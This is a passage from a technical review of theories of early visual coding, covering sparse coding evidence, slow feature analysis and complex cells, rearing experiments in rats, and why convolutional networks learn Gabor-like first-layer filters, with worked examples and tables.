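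One would expect this if V1 neurons compete to explain the image, as units do in a sparse coding model. But suppression can raise S without improving the code. Suppose a neuron's responses to four images are 1, 2, 3 and 6, which gives S = 0.37. Subtracting 2 from each response and setting negative values to zero leaves 0, 0, 1 and 4. S rises to 0.84, but the neuron no longer distinguishes the first two images. A sparse code also has to preserve information, which S doesn't measure.

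There is also no agreed value of S above which a cortex counts as sparse, as Zylberberg and colleagues point out. They add that other experiments have reported dense activity, or a mixture of sparse and dense. Berkes, White and Fiser (2009), in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*, avoided the problem by looking at changes in sparseness. Activity should become sparser as a young animal learns to see if experience tunes V1 for sparseness, and anaesthesia should make activity less sparse if the awake cortex actively maintains a sparse code.

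Berkes and colleagues recorded responses to natural movies in ferrets of different ages, and in rats that were awake or under different levels of anaesthesia. Contrary to what sparse coding predicts, lifetime and population sparseness fell with visual experience in the ferrets, and activity in the rats was sparser under anaesthesia than when they were awake.

*Sparse coding models can exhibit decreasing sparseness while learning sparse codes for natural images* (Zylberberg and DeWeese, 2013) replied to the developmental result. It showed that in some models that regulate firing rates, activity can start out very sparse and become less so as the network learns, yet still end up reasonably sparse with V1-like receptive fields. The ferret data therefore don't rule out a sparse code in the adult. But if sparse coding is compatible with sparseness rising or falling during development, measuring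 the trend is a weak test of it. The models also make sparseness look more like a level that V1 regulates than a quantity it maximises.

### How V1 spreads variance across a population

Recording thousands of neurons at once lets researchers measure how much their responses overlap. In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, Stringer and colleagues (2019) imaged about 10,000 neurons at a time in the V1 of awake mice while showing them 2,800 natural images twice each. They kept only the variation in responses that repeated across the two showings, which removes activity unrelated to the image, and broke it down into principal components.

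The variance of the n-th component fell roughly as 1/n. In a whitened code, all the components would have the same variance. In a very low-dimensional code, a handful of components would contain nearly all of it. With 1,000 components, the three cases look like this:

| Spectrum | Share in first 10 components | Share in first 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal variances | 1% | 10% |
| 1/n | 39% | 69% |
| Only 10 components active | 100% | 100% |

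The 1/n pattern persisted when Stringer and colleagues whitened the images, so it did not come simply from the power spectrum of photographs. They suggest that it reflects a compromise between efficiency and smoothness, where a smooth code is one in which a tiny change in the image causes only a small change in the response. They proved that for stimuli that vary in d dimensions, the variances of a smooth code must fall faster than 1/n^(1 + 2/d). For natural images d is very large, so this limit is close to 1/n. When they showed the mice sets of images with fewer dimensions, the variances fell faster, as the theory predicts.

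The exact shape of the curve is open to dispute. Pospisil and Pillow (2024) reanalysed the mouse data in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* and found that the variance of the later components falls faster than 1/n. This steeper decline means V1 is further from full decorrelation than a 1/n curve would imply.

These results are evidence against the idea that V1 removes as much redundancy as possible, at least in mice. They don't directly contradict sparse coding, since a population can be sparse and still have correlated responses. The sparse coding models discussed so far don't include smoothness as an objective.

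### Cells that the tests leave out

All these comparisons cover only part of V1. In *How close are we to understanding V1?*, Olshausen and Field (2005) estimated that about 85 per cent of V1's function remained unexplained. They combined the share of response variance that models could predict with the share of V1 neurons that experimenters had adequately sampled. Inadequate sampling is a particular problem for tests of sparse coding, because experimenters lowering an electrode into the cortex usually notice a neuron only when it fires. If V1 is as sparse as the theory requires, many of its neurons fire so rarely that such recordings would tend to miss them.

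## Can a preference for slow signals explain complex cells?

Linear sparse coding produces units like simple cells, each tuned to a pattern at one exact position. Complex cells keep responding when an edge at their preferred orientation shifts slightly, whereas a linear filter's output changes sign when the bright and dark bars of a grating swap places.

The classical description of a complex cell, the energy model, adds the squared outputs of two otherwise identical Gabor filters whose bars lie a quarter of a cycle apart. As a grating drifts past, one output follows a sine and the other a cosine:

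| Shift of the grating (cycles) | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/8 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3/8 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Squaring a single filter's output would not be enough, because the square still rises and falls, twice per cycle. Only the sum stays constant.

The energy model describes what complex cells do but doesn't explain why the cortex has them. Berkes and Wiskott (2005), in *Slow feature analysis yields a rich repertoire of complex cell properties*, look for an explanation in how signals change over time. The light reaching a single retinal receptor changes quickly, since even a small eye movement can expose it to a different bit of texture. The objects in the scene usually change much more slowly. If a unit's output varies slowly while its input varies quickly, the output probably reflects something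 about the objects, and it should be fairly robust to common changes such as shifts and rotations.

### A Hebbian rule with a memory

Földiák (1991), in *Learning Invariance from Transformation Sequences*, turned this idea into a learning rule. His trace rule is a version of Hebbian learning that replaces the receiving neuron's current activity y with ȳ, a fading average of its recent activity. For weights w and input x,

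$$\bar y(t) = (1-\delta)\,\bar y(t-1) + \delta\, y(t), \qquad \Delta w = \gamma\, \bar y(t)\,\big(x(t) - w\big)$$

where γ is the learning rate and δ sets how quickly the memory fades.

Suppose a cell receives input from three simple cells that prefer vertical edges at neighbouring positions, and its weights are 1, 0.1 and 0.1. With δ = 0.5, a vertical edge that sweeps across the three positions produces these values:

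| Position of the edge | Response y | Trace ȳ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

If we ignore the −w term, which only limits the weights, ordinary Hebbian learning would strengthen the second connection a tenth as much as the first, while the trace rule would strengthen it six-tenths as much. After many sweeps in both directions, the cell responds to a vertical edge at any of the three positions. It doesn't learn to respond to horizontal edges, because vertical edges rarely turn into horizontal ones.

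Földiák's network learned to tolerate shifts in retinal position, and he suggested that complex cells and neurons in higher visual areas might learn similarly. But Matteucci, Piasini and Zoccolan (2024), in *Unsupervised learning of mid-level visual representations*, point out that his scheme starts from a ready-made bank of simple cells. It explains how a cell could pool simple cells, but not where they come from.

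### Slow feature analysis

Wiskott and Sejnowski (2002), in *Slow Feature Analysis*, introduced a method that can start from the pixels. Given an input x(t) that changes over time, it looks for functions gⱼ whose outputs yⱼ(t) = gⱼ(x(t)) vary as slowly as possible. It measures variation by the mean squared time derivative,

$$\Delta(y_j) = \langle \dot y_j^2 \rangle$$

and minimises this subject to

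$$\langle y_j \rangle = 0, \qquad \langle y_j^2 \rangle = 1, \qquad \langle y_i y_j \rangle = 0 \;\text{ for } i < j$$

where the angle brackets are averages over time.

Without constraints, the slowest output would be a constant, which carries no information. Requiring unit variance excludes constants. The zero-mean constraint is mostly a convenience, but it makes ⟨yⱼ²⟩ equal to the variance. Without it, a constant output of 1 would satisfy ⟨yⱼ²⟩ = 1. Requiring the outputs to be uncorrelated prevents different units from learning the same slow signal. It also orders the units by slowness, because each one represents the slowest signal uncorrelated with those before it.

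The functions also have to compute their outputs from the current input alone. Otherwise a unit could make any signal slow by averaging it over a long period. With this restriction, the output can be slow only if something underlying the input changes slowly.

If the functions are linear, so that y = w·x, the solution takes only some matrix algebra. Let A be the covariance matrix of the input's time derivatives and B the covariance matrix of the input itself. The mean squared derivative of the output is then wᵀAw, and its variance is wᵀBw. The weights that minimise the ratio of the two satisfy

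$$A w_j = \lambda_j B w_j$$

This is a generalised eigenvalue problem. Each eigenvalue λⱼ equals Δ(yⱼ), so the smallest eigenvalue belongs to the slowest output. A standard routine finds all the solutions at once and cannot get stuck in a local minimum.

Slow feature analysis can also find the rotation that whitening leaves undetermined. For example, the signals √2 sin t and √2 sin 3t are white, with Δ values of 1 and 9. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two outputs that are also white but have Δ values of 5 each. The method recovers the first signal because no unit-variance mixture of the two is slower. It uses the order in which the inputs arrive, so unlike ICA it does not need non-Gaussian data to separate the signals. They separate because the method finds the slowest output first, much as numbering the units fixed the axes in Sanger's rule. Minimising the sum of the Δ values would not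 separate them, because the sum is 10 both before and after the rotation.

Linear functions can't behave like complex cells, so the method first expands the input. Two pixels x₁ and x₂ become the list (x₁², x₁x₂, x₂², x₁, x₂), with the average of each entry subtracted. Any quadratic function of the pixels is a linear function of this list, apart from a constant, so the same eigenvalue problem gives the slowest quadratic functions. The drawback is that the list gets long, with 5,150 entries for 100 inputs.

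The energy model is one of these quadratic functions. Suppose a grating drifts by one cycle every 10 frames while its contrast slowly rises and falls over 100 frames. The output of each of the model's two Gabor filters oscillates about once every 10 frames, and its square about once every 5. The sum of the two squares follows only the contrast, so it changes much more slowly than either filter's output.

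### Complex cells from moving images

Berkes and Wiskott trained slow feature analysis on 250,000 frames of image sequences, made by simultaneously shifting, turning and zooming a 16 × 16 pixel window over 36 photographs. The standard deviation between frames was 3.56 pixels in each direction for shifts and about 7 degrees for turns. Each input was a pair of successive frames, so units could become sensitive to motion. PCA reduced the 512 pixel values in each pair to 100 numbers before the quadratic expansion.

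They analysed the 100 slowest of the 5,150 resulting functions, because the faster ones varied almost as quickly as the pixels. Ninety-eight of them responded most strongly to a Gabor-like pattern and were largely insensitive to its phase. Of the other two, one responded to the average brightness of the patch and the other to the square of that average.

Physiologists classify a cell as complex if the part of its response that fluctuates at a drifting grating's frequency is smaller than its mean response. All 100 units passed this test, with a highest ratio of 0.16 against a threshold of 1. But the test is too easy for quadratic functions, because even a single squared Gabor filter would pass, since its output fluctuates at twice the grating's frequency. Better evidence comes from maps of the units' responses to gratings, which showed no oscillation as the phase changed.

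The units also had properties that real complex cells have but the energy model lacks. The energy model only adds squares, whereas most of the learned functions also subtract some, so certain patterns inhibit the units. Ten units responded at least 20 per cent less when a grating became too long, and seven when it became too wide. Some strongly preferred one direction of motion.

The quantitative match was mixed. The range of orientations that the units responded to did not differ significantly from published measurements. Their spatial frequency tuning was mostly between 0.3 and 1.4 octaves wide, with a peak at 0.5, while the widths for real complex cells were spread fairly evenly. Berkes and Wiskott could not fully explain the difference. Still, the result is impressive, because one objective with no term for direction selectivity or inhibition produced many known properties of complex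 cells at once.

Berkes and Wiskott chose how the window moved, so they partly determined which shifts their units learned to tolerate. Körding and colleagues (2004), in *How Are Complex Cell Properties Adapted to the Statistics of Natural Stimuli?*, used movies from a camera carried by a freely moving cat. They trained simulated neurons to keep their activity stable over time, and these neurons also tolerated shifts in position, as complex cells do.

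The training sequences largely determine which changes a slow unit learns to tolerate. Wiskott and Sejnowski found that a single hierarchical network could learn to tolerate changes in an object's position, size, rotation or contrast, depending only on which of these changed during training. It performed worse when it had to learn several at once. Eye movements also affect the training sequences. *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* reports that two slowness-based models learned better object representations from images that followed toddlers' real gaze than from images with random eye movements or none.

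The training sequences need not come from natural scenes. Before an animal's eyes open, waves of spontaneous activity spread across its retina. Dähne, Wilbert and Wiskott (2014), in *Slow Feature Analysis on Retinal Waves Leads to V1 Complex Cells*, trained the method on simulations of these waves, and 45 of the 50 units they examined counted as complex. They predict that some animals have complex cells at or soon after birth, and suggest foals and giraffe calves as likely cases because both can follow their mothers within an hour of birth. If they are right, complex cells would be evidence of adaptation to smoothly moving patterns, not necessarily to natural scenes.

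### Phase invariance from still images

Slowness isn't the only objective that produces units like complex cells. Hyvärinen and Hoyer (2000), in *Emergence of Phase- and Shift-Invariant Features*, obtained them from still photographs. Their method, independent subspace analysis, is a variant of ICA that divides the filters into small groups. It makes the groups as independent of one another as possible, but filters within a group can depend on each other. On whitened images, with filters at right angles and of unit length, this amounts to minimising

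$$\Big\langle \sum_k S\Big(\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i \in \text{group } k} (w_i \cdot x)^2}\Big) \Big\rangle$$

where S is a sparseness penalty and the average is now over images. The expression under the square root is the energy model's sum of squares.

In a group of two filters a quarter of a cycle apart, an edge might produce outputs of (1, 0) at one position and (0.71, 0.71) at a slightly different one. With the absolute value as the penalty, ordinary sparse coding penalises the second pair more, but the group penalty is 1 for both, so the exact position of the edge does not affect the group penalty. When Hyvärinen and Hoyer trained the model on photographs, each group ended up with filters that had similar positions, orientations and frequencies but different phases.

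Independent subspace analysis can do without video because still photographs contain edges at every position. The presence of an edge and its exact position vary separately from patch to patch, much as they do when an edge moves. However, the method fixes in advance that units square their filters' outputs and add them up in groups of a given size. Slow feature analysis only requires that the functions be quadratic, and it learns the pooling. This favours slowness, but we cannot tell from finding complex cells in V1 which objective produced them.

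Favouring continuity over time does not always lead to complex cells either. In *Simple-Cell-Like Receptive Fields Maximize Temporal Coherence in Natural Video*, Hurri and Hyvärinen (2003) kept the units linear and maximised the correlation between the strength of each unit's output at one moment and its strength a moment later. A filter's output changes sign as an edge drifts past, but strong outputs of either sign tend to follow one another. The resulting filters were localised and oriented, like those of simple cells. With a preference for continuity, linear units become like simple cells and quadratic units like complex cells, so the result depends on the encoder as well as the objective.

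### Swapping objects during an eye movement

Simulations can show that slowness is sufficient to produce complex cells, but not that real neurons learn from continuity over time. To test this, experimenters have to break the continuity and see whether the neurons change.

Li and DiCarlo (2008), in *Unsupervised Natural Experience Rapidly Alters Invariant Object Representation in Visual Cortex*, did this in monkeys. They recorded from inferotemporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the object-recognition pathway, where neurons prefer certain objects and largely keep those preferences wherever the object appears. The monkeys moved their eyes towards objects that appeared away from the centre of gaze. At one chosen position, the researchers swapped object A for object B, or B for A, during the eye movement. If IT neurons link images that follow one another, a neuron that prefers A should begin to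 respond to B at that position as though it were A.

The neurons changed in this way, with their preference weakening at the swapped position and in some cases reversing. *Unsupervised Natural Visual Experience Rapidly Reshapes Size-Invariant Object Representation in Inferior Temporal Cortex* (Li and DiCarlo, 2010) extended the result from position to size. According to Matteucci and colleagues, the changes developed over a few hours of exposure and did not depend on the size or timing of rewards. This makes it unlikely that the monkeys were simply learning what earned a reward.

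People make related mistakes. After watching a rotating head whose face gradually changed from A to B, they tended to treat the two faces as views of the same person. Matteucci and colleagues also describe a model of IT neurons that *Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity* tested. Its learning rule reduces the difference between responses to successive images. The model reproduced the changes in monkey IT, and a linear readout of its activity accounted for changes in how well people told objects apart after seeing the same sequences.

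IT is several stages beyond V1, and the monkeys were adults. The results show that the visual system can adjust an existing tolerance, but not that complex cells acquire their tolerance through experience.

### Raising rats on scrambled movies

Matteucci and Zoccolan (2020), in *Unsupervised experience with temporal continuity of the visual environment is causally involved*, tested complex cells directly. They kept 18 newborn rats in light-proof cabinets except for four hours a day in a transparent basin surrounded by screens. This lasted from day 14, when the eyes open, until day 60, well after the critical period in which experience most strongly shapes the visual cortex. Eight rats watched 16 natural movies, and the other ten watched the same movies with the frames in scrambled order.

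The rats that saw scrambled movies had considerably fewer complex cells, and the remaining ones were worse at signalling an edge's orientation across different positions. Simple cells developed normally, and orientation tuning was equally sharp in both groups.

This experiment distinguishes two explanations that simulations could not. Scrambling leaves every frame intact, so a model that learns only from still images, such as independent subspace analysis, predicts the same complex cells in both groups. The difference between the groups is good evidence that the development of complex cells depends on the order of images. Scrambled movies also flicker much more than natural ones, which might have harmed development in other ways. But general damage would probably have affected simple cells too.

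The scrambled movies did not eliminate complex cells. Genes, retinal waves or the statistics of still images could account for those that remained, but the experiment can't show how much each contributes.

Other evidence also suggests that simple cells do not need continuity to develop. *A Structured Model of Video Reproduces Primary Visual Cortical Organisation* found that its model still learned filters like those of simple cells from shuffled video, and predicts that animals raised under strobe lighting would develop simple cells. Cats raised under a strobe flashing eight times a second had simple cells with largely intact spatial structure, although their receptive fields were wider than normal.

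V1 seems less adaptable in adult rats. In *Unsupervised Temporal Contiguity Experience Does Not Break the Invariance of Orientation Selectivity*, Crijns, Kaliukhovich and colleagues (2019) repeatedly showed eight rats a grating that changed in spatial frequency and sometimes also changed in orientation at the same moment. If V1 neurons learned from such sequences, their orientation preferences should have changed at the swapped frequency, as object preferences did at the swapped position in monkey IT. The neurons responded to the changes in orientation, but their preferences stayed the same. Matteucci and colleagues suggest that V1 fixes its tuning early in life while IT remains adaptable. That is plausible, but the two experiments also differed in species and in the kind of tolerance they tested.

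Recordings from further along the visual pathway fit the slowness account too. Piasini, Soltuzu and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal stability of stimulus representation increases along rodent visual cortical hierarchies*, showed movies to rats and found that activity representing the stimulus lasted longer in later visual areas than in V1. The difference was only about 50 milliseconds for the movies in general, but more than a second for segments showing isolated objects. A reanalysis of recordings from mice gave similar results. The theory predicts slower activity, but recurrent connections that hold signals for longer might also produce it, regardless of what the neurons learned.

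*Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks* still describes the experimental evidence for theories of unsupervised learning as a few indirect observations, including the changes in monkey IT. The rat experiment is more direct, but it supports learning from continuity in general rather than slow feature analysis in particular. Matteucci and colleagues cite a learning rule by Halvagal and colleagues that combines a Hebbian term with one for predicting future inputs. The rule reproduces the changes in monkey IT and the effects of scrambled movies on rats, so a preference for predictable signals could explain these experiments as well as a preference for slow ones could.

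## Why do image classifiers learn Gabor-like filters in their first layer?

The models discussed so far learned features like those in V1 from objectives that reward sparse, independent or slow outputs. The first layer of an ordinary image classifier usually learns Gabor-like filters too, even though its loss depends only on how well the network predicts the labels.

Most of the evidence comes from convolutional neural networks (CNNs). The first layer of a CNN applies a set of small filters at every position in the image, and each filter produces a map of its outputs, called a channel. A threshold sets negative outputs to zero. Each later layer filters the channels of the layer before it, and the last layer gives a score for each category. Gradient descent adjusts the weights in all layers together to reduce the classification error.

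### The same filters under different losses

Krizhevsky and colleagues won a major image recognition contest in 2012 with AlexNet, a CNN that learned to sort photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories. Its first layer contained oriented, Gabor-like filters. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) report in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* that networks trained on photographs all tend to learn first-layer features that resemble either Gabor filters or blobs of colour. Their examples include a classifier, a network that models the distribution of images without labels, and one that learns sparse representations.

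Gabor filters and colour units also make up most of the first layer of InceptionV1, a later classifier from Google. Its colour units compare nearly complementary colours, such as blue and yellow. Its Gabor filters almost always come in pairs of opposite sign. Each filter in a pair keeps the responses that the threshold removes from the other, as ON and OFF cells do.

Yosinski and colleagues add that researchers who find anything else in the first layer suspect a software bug or badly chosen settings. The pattern must be very reliable for researchers to use it as a check. But this habit also makes the pattern look more reliable than it is, because researchers are more likely to retrain networks with unusual filters than to publish them.

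Image classifiers might learn Gabor-like filters because object recognition requires them. Alternatively, the statistics of photographs might favour these filters under almost any objective, as the results on sparse coding and ICA suggest. The architecture and gradient descent might also produce them regardless of the task.

### Does recognition need these filters?

Yosinski and colleagues randomly split ImageNet's categories in half and trained an eight-layer network like AlexNet on each half. They then copied the first few layers of one network into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on the other half of the categories. Accuracy fell almost not at all when they copied one or two layers, but considerably more when they copied four or more. The early filters are therefore not specific to the categories they were trained on, but other filters might have worked just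 as well.

Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, froze the first layer at its random initial weights and trained only the layers above it. They used VGG networks, a family of CNNs with small filters, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The deeper networks performed about as well with a random first layer as with a learned one.

Yosinski and colleagues had found the opposite with their larger network on ImageNet. Accuracy fell quickly when they made the first one or two layers random, and was close to chance with three or more. They caution that the random filters might have worked with different settings.

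Filter size may explain much of the disagreement. A VGG filter covers 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, or 27 numbers, and the first layer has 64 filters. Before the threshold, 64 random filters almost certainly keep all the information in those 27 numbers, so the next layer can recombine it. An AlexNet filter covers 11 × 11 pixels in three colours, or 363 numbers, and the first layer has fewer than 363 filters. Random filters must therefore discard part of the information in each patch, regardless of what is useful. The VGG result shows only that some networks don't need Gabor-like filters.

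### Comparing frequency tuning

Chowers and Weiss also wanted to measure how similar first layers are across networks. Comparing filters one by one is awkward because networks can learn similar filters in a different order or in different mixtures. They instead measured how sensitive the whole set is to each principal component of the image patches. For K filters wₖ and a component uᵢ, the energy profile is

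$$e_i^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(w_k \cdot u_i)^2$$

The principal components of photographs are close to gratings, so the profile mainly shows which spatial frequencies the layer passes. Random initial filters have a roughly flat profile. After training, the profile peaks at intermediate frequencies and is low for very coarse and very fine ones. The correlations between profiles were as follows, where ResNet is another family of CNNs, CIFAR-100 has 100 categories and CelebA consists of photographs of faces:

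| Profiles compared | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG from different random starts | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| VGG and ResNet | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| VGG with true labels and with random labels | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| VGG before and after training | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.18 |

Training on random labels provides the most informative comparison. A network trained this way can only memorise which label goes with which image, because nothing visible distinguishes the categories. If networks learned intermediate frequencies because they help to recognise objects, we would not expect this network to learn them. The similar profiles are therefore strong evidence against that explanation, at least for frequency tuning.

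### How gradient descent can whiten

To explain the profile, Chowers and Weiss analysed a much simpler network. It has one layer of filters and no threshold, and its output is the sum of the filters' outputs averaged over all positions. The output therefore depends only on the average filter. Let aᵢ be the component of that filter along uᵢ, λᵢ² the variance of the patches in that direction, and bᵢ the correlation between that component of the image and the label. Apart from constants, each step of gradient descent on the squared error changes aᵢ by η(bᵢ − λᵢ²aᵢ), where η is the learning rate. Starting from zero, after t steps this gives

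$$a_i(t) = \frac{b_i}{\lambda_i^2}\Big[1 - (1 - \eta\lambda_i^2)^t\Big]$$

The crucial assumption is that the labels are uncorrelated with the individual components. Random labels satisfy it by construction, and Chowers and Weiss found that the correlations are also close to zero for the true labels of CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet. Knowing how much fine vertical grating an average patch contains evidently says little about whether the image shows a dog. In a finite training set, however, chance correlations remain, and their typical size is proportional to λᵢ. Substituting λᵢ for bᵢ gives the predicted profile:

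$$e_i \propto \frac{1 - (1 - \eta\lambda_i^2)^t}{\lambda_i}$$

Early in training this is approximately proportional to λᵢ, so the coarse gratings with the most variance dominate. After very many steps it approaches 1/λᵢ, which is the gain of a whitening filter. In between, the network has whitened the high-variance components and barely started on the others. With variances of 100/f² and a learning rate of 0.005, the formula gives:

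| f | After 1 step | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.010 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.003 | 0.24 | 1.43 | 2.00 |

After 100 steps the filter is band-pass, much like the retinal filter that efficient coding predicts when there is noise. But this network has no noise and no objective that rewards efficiency. Fine gratings get a low gain only because gradient descent has not yet learned them.

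The formula gives a typical profile, and individual components can fall well above or below it. As the number of patches grows, the expected size of each chance correlation and the spread around it shrink together, so the spread stays at about three-quarters of the expected size. Chowers and Weiss's proof is therefore looser than they claim, because they argue that each chance correlation is close to its expected size when there are enough patches.

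The formula nevertheless fits real networks well. When Chowers and Weiss chose the number of steps that fitted best, its correlation with the profiles of trained networks was between 0.90 and 0.96 for ImageNet, CIFAR-10, CelebA and several two-category tasks. Trained first layers also remove some redundancy, as whitening should. Learned filters reduce the correlation between pixels ten apart from above 0.5 in the original images to about 0.2, while random filters hardly change it.

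Chowers and Weiss also ran two experiments that changed the data, which is a stronger test than fitting a curve. In the first, they amplified a single principal component in all the patches, and the learned profile changed as the formula predicts. In the second, they relabelled CIFAR-10 images by how much energy each had along one chosen component, so that the labels depended on a property of individual patches. The correlation between the profiles for these labels and for random labels fell to around zero. The task can therefore shape the first layer's frequency tuning, but ordinary object labels have little effect on it.

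The formula may also help explain the colour blobs. It favours components of intermediate variance. Red, green and blue values at a pixel are usually similar, so colour differences vary less than brightness at the same scale. A coarse colour pattern could therefore get about the same gain as a finer brightness pattern. This is only an inference from the formula, but it would fit with colour units being broad and edge units having finer stripes.

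### Localisation and orientation

An energy profile does not determine whether the filters are local or oriented. Like whitening, it stays the same when a rotation mixes the filters with one another, so Gabor filters, centre–surround filters and gratings that fill the whole patch can all have the same profile.

The linear network can't explain the variety of filters either. Because its output depends only on the average filter, gradient descent changes every filter by the same amount. If the initial weights are small, the filters all end up nearly identical, whereas a real first layer has edge filters at many orientations.

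Some of the localisation comes from the architecture, because a filter can't extend beyond its window. A window of 3 × 3 pixels makes every filter local and leaves little room for more than a crude edge. But the window doesn't explain why filters of 7 × 7 or 11 × 11 pixels have a preferred orientation.

The threshold is a likely part of the answer, since a rotation of the filters does change what the network computes once each output passes through a threshold. It also changes how the filters learn. For one patch x, gradient descent changes a unit's weights by

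$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\delta\, x \;\text{ if } w \cdot x > 0, \quad \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

where δ is the effect of the unit's output on the loss. The unit learns only from patches that exceed its threshold, so the average update can depend on more than pairwise correlations. This resembles the nonlinear Hebbian rules of Brito and Gerstner, most of which produced local, oriented filters on whitened photographs without any explicit sparseness term. The resemblance is suggestive, but δ also depends on the labels and on all the other units, so their result doesn't carry over directly.

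This idea would be easy to test by training a network on images with a natural power spectrum but scrambled phases. These images contain no recognisable objects to classify, but the network can still memorise random labels for them. If its first layer didn't learn oriented filters, the filters would have to depend on edges or other structure beyond pairwise correlations. If it still learned them, the architecture and learning rule would be a better explanation.

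### A narrow layer moves the oriented filters

Most CNNs have no counterpart to the retina, and their first layer applies oriented filters directly to pixels. Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues (2019) suspected, in *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex*, that this difference arises because the optic nerve limits the number of neurons that can carry signals out of the eye.

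Lindsey and colleagues trained CNNs to classify greyscale CIFAR-10 images. The first two layers modelled the retina and the rest modelled the visual areas of the brain. All the filters were 9 × 9. The layers normally had 32 channels, but in some networks they reduced the second layer, the retina's output, to four, two or one. They mapped each unit's receptive field by calculating how small changes to a blank image would affect its activity.

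With 32 channels throughout, most receptive fields in the second layer were oriented. With a bottleneck of four channels or fewer, the second layer had centre–surround fields and the third had mostly oriented ones. The oriented units took most of their input from centre–surround units lined up along the edge, as Hubel and Wiesel had proposed for V1. When Lindsey and colleagues added a second narrow layer to represent the LGN, that layer also had centre–surround fields, and oriented fields appeared only where the number of channels increased again.

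A single channel applies the same filter everywhere, so a filter tuned to vertical edges would lose most of the horizontal ones. A round filter responds equally to all orientations, so later layers can separate them. This argument is weaker for four channels, since each could in principle take a different orientation. But centre–surround fields also appeared when Lindsey and colleagues let every unit in the narrow layer learn its own filter, so the number of distinct filters isn't the critical limit. These units formed separate ON and OFF groups.

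The images and the task were the same with and without the bottleneck, so neither can explain the difference. Lindsey and colleagues also added noise to the images and a penalty on activity, similar to the conditions under which Karklin and Simoncelli had obtained centre–surround fields, but without a bottleneck the fields stayed oriented. These networks don't follow the usual pattern, because their first layer had no clear structure with or without a bottleneck.

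Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020), in *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, repeated the experiment in colour, training 2,490 networks. They called a unit opponent if some stimuli excited it and others inhibited it. With a bottleneck, almost all the units in the narrow layer were opponent for both position and colour. Units in the next layer became non-opponent. This is hard to reconcile with the oriented fields that Lindsey and colleagues found there, since an oriented field is opponent for position. The two studies measured units differently, which may explain some of the discrepancy.

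Lindsey and colleagues found that the retinal output also depended on how many layers followed the bottleneck. With many layers, the output was nearly linear and kept more information about the image, while with few it was less linear and made the categories easier to separate. The deeper networks preserved information as a by-product of learning to classify, which may be one reason efficient coding works as well as it does for primate midget cells.

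Slapik (2025), in *Computational evidence for an inverse relationship between retinal and brain complexity*, found a related effect without a bottleneck. He trained small CNNs with two to five layers on CIFAR-10. In the shallowest networks, first-layer units responded more selectively to particular categories, and their outputs had heavier tails, a common sign of sparseness. Neither property was part of the loss. First-layer features therefore depend partly on what the later layers can compute, not only on image statistics.

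### Shared patterns in later layers

Similar filters also recur deeper in the network. In *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, Guth and Ménard (2024) separated the spatial patterns of each layer's filters from the way the layer combines channels. They then calculated the principal components of each layer's spatial filters. In a VGG network, the first layer had its own set of components, but all later layers had nearly the same set. That shared set also barely changed with filter size or dataset, and training on random labels distorted it only slightly.

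Guth and Ménard then built networks whose spatial filters were fixed copies of the five leading components and their negatives. These networks learned only how to combine channels, yet they recovered most of the original performance.

The channel weights depended much more on the task. Networks trained on different sets of photographs had similar channel weights in the early and middle layers, but the similarity faded with depth. Two networks trained on different random labels also had similar weights up to about the fifth layer. But the similarity between networks trained on true labels and those trained on random labels was only about 0.2, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the most that sampling noise allows. Networks that memorise images and networks that recognise them thus learn similar spatial patterns but combine them differently. However, the principal components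 of a set of filters, like an energy profile, don't show what the individual filters look like.

### Transformers and self-supervised networks

These explanations would be easier to tell apart in networks that are not convolutional. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, which usually don't overlap, and multiplies the pixels of each patch by the same learned matrix. The rows of that matrix are filters, so one can calculate their energy profile and inspect their shapes. The patches are often 16 × 16 pixels, so a filter can spread over a much larger area than in a 3 × 3 window. Small, oriented filters in a transformer would therefore be better evidence that image statistics produce localisation than similar filters in a convolutional network.

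Self-supervised networks, which learn from images without human labels, would test the whitening theory. The theory assumes that the training target is uncorrelated with the components of individual patches. This assumption is clearly false for a network that learns to fill in missing pixels, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. If such a network still learned the same energy profile as a classifier, the chance correlations in Chowers and Weiss's derivation could not be the general reason for that profile.

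## Which objectives best predict responses in higher visual cortex?

The ventral stream, a pathway that supports object recognition, runs from V1 through V2 and V4 to inferior temporal cortex (IT). No formula as simple as the Gabor function describes what neurons in V4 or IT respond to, so researchers can't test an objective there by inspecting the filters it produces. Instead, they train a network on the objective, show the same images to the network and to an animal or person, and measure how well the network's activity predicts the brain's.

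### Scoring a network against the brain

Most of these studies use an encoding model, a fixed network followed by a fitted regression. Güçlü and van Gerven (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks Reveal a Gradient in the Complexity of Neural Representations*, give a simple example. A trained CNN turns each photograph x into a list of activations fⱼ(x). A linear regression then combines them to predict the response of one voxel, a small block of brain tissue in a functional MRI (fMRI) scan:

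$$\hat r(x) = b_0 + \sum_j b_j f_j(x)$$

Güçlü and van Gerven fitted the weights b on 1,750 photographs and tested the predictions on 120 others. The separate test is essential because a layer with more units than training images can fit almost any responses, even if its units have nothing to do with the brain. They used ridge regression, which limits overfitting by penalising large weights.

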